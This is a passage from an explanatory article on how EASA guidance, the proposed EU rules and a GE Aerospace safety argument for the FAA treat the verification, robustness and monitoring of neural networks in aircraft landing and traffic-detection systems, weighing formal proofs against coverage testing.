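EASA does not set a perturbation budget or a tolerance. Under another objective, LM-02, the applicant states its own metrics for stability and robustness and the levels it considers acceptable. For the runway extractor, an applicant might propose that changing every pixel value by two grey levels must not move the vanishing point by more than two pixels. The authority would then have to compare that budget with the noise of the actual camera.

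It is odd that EASA mentions formal methods under LM-13, because most existing proofs concern small changes to an input, which is the subject of LM-12. The MLEAP consortium later recommended formal methods for LM-12 and statistical tests for LM-13. EASA's example partly explains the choice, because it uses an exact solver to supply counterexamples instead of proofs. EASA suggests that the solver imitate an adversary searching for inputs that break the network. The engineers then add these inputs to their data and retrain.

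EASA also points out elsewhere in the paper that returning to an earlier step of the process, as retraining does, may invalidate the test set, and the engineers may then need a new, independent one. Adding the solver's results to the training data would certainly invalidate the test set if the solver started its search from test images. The engineers can avoid that particular problem by starting from training images.

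EASA's strongest wording on formal methods, in the notes on IMP-06, does not require a proof. In the introduction to the same step, EASA lists three ways to show that the conversion preserved the model's properties: analysing the implementation, obtaining the same results on the same test set, or using formal methods. Matching test results, unlike a proof, cannot bound the conversion error ε′ for every input in a box.

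Under IMP-01, the applicant also sets the tolerance for differences between the two models' outputs. EASA does not say whether this tolerance applies to every input or to the average difference. Carrying a robustness proof over from one model to the other requires a tolerance that applies to every input.

The choice between testing and proof also affects IMP-07, which calls for an analysis of differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the inference model. An applicant can skip this analysis by verifying all the model's properties on the target computer. An applicant who relies on a proof tool would probably still need the analysis, because the tool works from a description of the network. EASA adds that graphics processors need their own guidance because existing hardware guidance does not account for them. Daedalean used a graphics processor in its flight tests.

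LM-13 includes adversarial test cases, but the notes on IMP-10 cover only edge cases, corner cases and images outside the design domain. Read literally, they would let an applicant run adversarial tests on the trained model but not on the converted one. This is risky because coarse rounding can make a network more sensitive, as it did with the 4-bit digit classifier.

Changes after approval can reopen these questions. If an applicant wants to use an approved function at another airport, LM-12, LM-13, IMP-09 and IMP-10 apply again. Daedalean's much larger errors on unseen runways show why this matters for landing. If the applicant changes only the onboard computer, EASA expects the trained model's objectives to be unaffected, but the inference model's objectives apply again. A proof about the trained model would remain usable, but the engineers would have to redo the work on the inference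 model.

### Which systems EASA will consider first

EASA adjusts its objectives according to the assurance level and the AI level, which describes how the system shares work with people. Depending on these levels, the applicant must satisfy an objective with independence (someone other than the developer checks the work), must satisfy it without independence, or may decide whether to satisfy it.

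EASA will not at first accept applications if any "AI/ML constituent" includes an item at level A or B, the most critical levels. A constituent is the part of a system that contains the network and the software grouped with it. EASA cites little operating experience and the lack of means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at these levels.

Balduzzi and colleagues rated the guidance function of Daedalean's landing system at level C when it advises a pilot, so EASA could consider that use. They rated it at level A in an autonomous aircraft, which puts that use over the limit. Landing without a pilot would also belong to AI Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover.

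The limit could exclude the traffic detector even if it only assists the pilot. Cima and colleagues rate misleading information about a threatening aircraft as hazardous, which normally requires level B. They may have had grounds for assigning a lower level, but the levels they assigned are confidential.

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give redundant, independent items a lower development assurance level than the function they support together. EASA does not allow this for items within AI/ML constituents. Averaging the outputs of the four networks in the runway extractor therefore would not justify giving each network a lower level.

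The limit also applies regardless of how strong the evidence is. At level A or B, EASA's initial policy would exclude even a small collision-avoidance network whose properties had all been proved, although Cofer would accept such simple networks.

### The proposed rules and the EU AI Act

EASA is turning its guidance into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. It expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety.

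The specifications are generic. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate them into the regulations of each aviation domain. EASA lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone airspace in its terms of reference for the task, and says it intends to amend all related certification specifications. Landing systems would be affected mainly at that second stage, when the generic specifications are incorporated into the rules for aircraft and equipment.

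The AI Act affects aircraft systems indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems (Section 2) into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 15, in that section, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act defines robustness more broadly than EASA does, as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve it through redundancy, including backup plans. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A landing system that detected a bad output and returned control to the pilot might therefore count as robust under the Act, even if a change of one grey level could cause the bad output. EASA's LM-12 would still require the applicant to examine the network's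 sensitivity. Article 15 sets no perturbation budget and does not require formal verification.

The rules were still unfinished in September 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists NPA 2025-07 among its recent work but no adopted decision or second proposal. The paper includes "robustness testing" in the evidence for AI assurance and does not mention formal methods. The questions it suggests authorities ask applicants include how they verified that the model meets its robustness properties and whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. Applicants could answer these with tests, proofs or both.

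EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. This brings autonomous landing into the scope of the guidance, although the draft does not provide a route to approval.

Applicants may eventually find more detailed methods in an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on the subject since 2019 and published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for the standard. EASA's September 2026 paper does not list the standard.

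EASA expects standards from this committee to help complete its means of compliance. A published standard can do this only once an authority recognises it, as EASA does for DO-178C through a separate document, AMC 20-115D.

### The FAA and the GE Aerospace argument

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* advises using existing standards where possible. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) follow this advice but look for another way to assure the neural network itself. They work mainly at GE Aerospace and wrote the report for the FAA, but it does not constitute FAA policy, according to its notice.

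Their route uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. The applicant argues that a product has three properties:

- Intent: the specified behaviour is a correct and complete account of what the stakeholders want.
- Correctness: the product does what the specification says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

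Each claim rests on premises, and engineers must support every premise with evidence. They can choose the evidence because the approach prescribes no tool or procedure, so either a formal proof or a test could support a premise. Paul and colleagues mention robustness and stability as local properties that engineers can connect to the system's safety through the Correctness argument.

Paul and colleagues apply this approach to a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a unit containing an input filter and a neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between them. A flight management system compares the three results and sends corrections to the autopilot. They assume level A for research purposes.

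The network is small enough that exact verification tools are worth trying. Its original creators reduced each image to 8 × 16 grey values so that they could evaluate the network with Marabou, the solver that Collins later used on a collision-avoidance network. If the first of the four listed layers is the 128 input values, only 32 hidden neurons remain. These have at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of on and off states, and a solver can rule out many of them early. The network has about 2,300 parameters, a thousandth as many as one of the runway extractor's four networks.

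Even so, Paul and colleagues report no proof that the network in their example is robust. When they chose the example, they gave "existing verification evidence" a weight of zero and "publishability" the highest weight. They were more interested in testing the structure of a safety argument than in assessing the network. The example shows how robustness would fit into a level A safety argument.

In Paul and colleagues' hazard assessment, a "robustness failure" occurs when ordinary noise or distortion that was missing from the training data makes the network produce wrong corrections. They address this by requiring the training data to include altered images covering all known, non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. They leave the quality of this requirement outside the scope of their work.

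This is weaker than a requirement on the network's behaviour, because engineers can train on every known variation and still get a network that fails on some of them. The word "non-adversarial" also excludes the deliberate attacks that EASA includes in its notes on LM-13. A stronger requirement would state a perturbation budget and a maximum error in metres and degrees, and engineers could try to prove that the network meets it.

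A proof would also have to account for the image preparation, which the GE argument treats as a separate component. The software divides the picture into 128 blocks, averages the 16 brightest pixels in each, and shifts all the averages so that their mean is 0.5. If noise changes each pixel by at most one grey level, each block average changes by at most one level before the shift. But if one block brightens by a full level while the others darken by one, the shift adds almost another level to the bright block. A proof for one grey level of noise in the picture must therefore cover changes of almost two levels at the network's input.

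The training images come from a flight simulator and show a single runway from a camera on the right wing. Networks for the nose and left-wing cameras would need their own data because those cameras would have different views. The network trained on all lighting conditions had a squared error four to six times larger at night than in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud.

Paul and colleagues accept that a network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image, and that requirements on the network cannot control this. They rely on the flight management system to detect such errors, and it must announce a failure when all three corrections disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They do not give the length of a cycle, but at six cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would travel about 50 metres before the announcement.

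The comparison works best when the three networks make unrelated errors. If they were trained on similar data and all make the same mistake at night, their corrections could agree and still be wrong. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a notional example and list how to reliably detect network failures at runtime as an open question.

They also believe that checking the network twice against independent data, once after training and optimisation and once on the target platform, will effectively identify any shortcomings. This is doubtful for small disturbances, which a test set hardly covers. EASA's objectives are more demanding here, because an applicant has to verify the stability of both models over the whole design domain as well as measure performance on test data.

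### No approved system to learn from

Neither EASA's September 2026 paper nor the GE report names a certified landing or traffic-detection system that relies on a neural network. EASA's Concept Paper of March 2024 described the first approvals as still to come. In 2026, EASA wrote that industry was already exploring AI to assist aircrew. Paul and colleagues note that flight management systems are not currently used for automated landing.

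The public reports on Daedalean's landing system and traffic detector are studies rather than product approvals, so they cannot show what evidence an authority accepted. The first applicant for a level C landing aid would have to propose its own budgets, tolerances and mix of tests and proofs, and get EASA's agreement on them.

### Proofs, coverage and monitoring

Collins Aerospace and the MLEAP consortium support using proofs as compliance evidence, within limits. On its ForMuLA page, EASA also lists proofs and supporting statistical techniques as possible verification activities. The case for proofs is strongest for sensor noise, because one proof covers more variations than anyone can test.

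*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical form of certification, points out that solver-based verification needs complete access to a network's structure and weights. A company that buys its network may not have that access. EASA's Concept Paper covers bought networks that arrive already converted, for instance as a software library. LM-12 and LM-13 do not apply to these, but IMP-09 and IMP-10 do, so the buyer still has to verify the network's stability. If it lacks access and the supplier doesn't help, it can only test the network.

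Coverage of the operating conditions is another concern. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that formal methods give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used them to show that a model fully matches its intended behaviour over a complete, discretised input space. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA demands evidence that the design domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, called hypercubes, to check data density and model stability in each.

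The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. If engineers describe landing conditions by eight parameters, such as distance, approach angle and sun height, and divide each into ten ranges, they get 100 million boxes. At six images a second, collecting one image for each box would take about 193 days of continuous recording, even if no two images fell in the same box.

For measuring performance, EASA asks under LM-16 for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which takes far fewer images. Eight parameters with ten ranges each form 28 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 2,800 combinations. If the images are spread evenly and independently over the ranges, about 1,100 of them have a 95% chance of including every combination. But a fault that needs three particular conditions at once, such as a low sun, a large sideways offset and a short distance, could go undetected. Each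 such triple occurs in one image in a thousand on average, so there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the 1,100 images contains it.

Under LM-16, stability evidence should cover the whole domain, and the allowance for pairs does not apply. EASA does not say how finely an applicant must divide the domain. At the 30 minutes per image that MLEAP needed for the dent detector, a proof in each of the 100 million boxes would take about 5,700 years on one server. Proofs around the 1,100 images chosen for pair coverage would take only 23 days but leave most of the domain uncovered.

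The GE argument relies more on monitoring, with input filters before the network and a comparison of outputs after it, to handle conditions that neither tests nor proofs anticipated. EASA also wants monitoring. Under objectives EXP-04 to EXP-07, the system should indicate its confidence and check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within the specified limits. EASA lists these objectives in addition to those on stability and robustness, so an applicant cannot substitute a monitor for verifying the network.

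For a landing aid at level C, most of the evidence would have to come from coverage and testing, because the largest errors Daedalean measured came from unfamiliar runways. Proofs would add most where tests are weakest, in checking small disturbances to a given image and bounding the error that conversion introduces. Bounding conversion error may be easier to justify to EASA, since IMP-06 is the objective for which it expects specific verification methods to be necessary.
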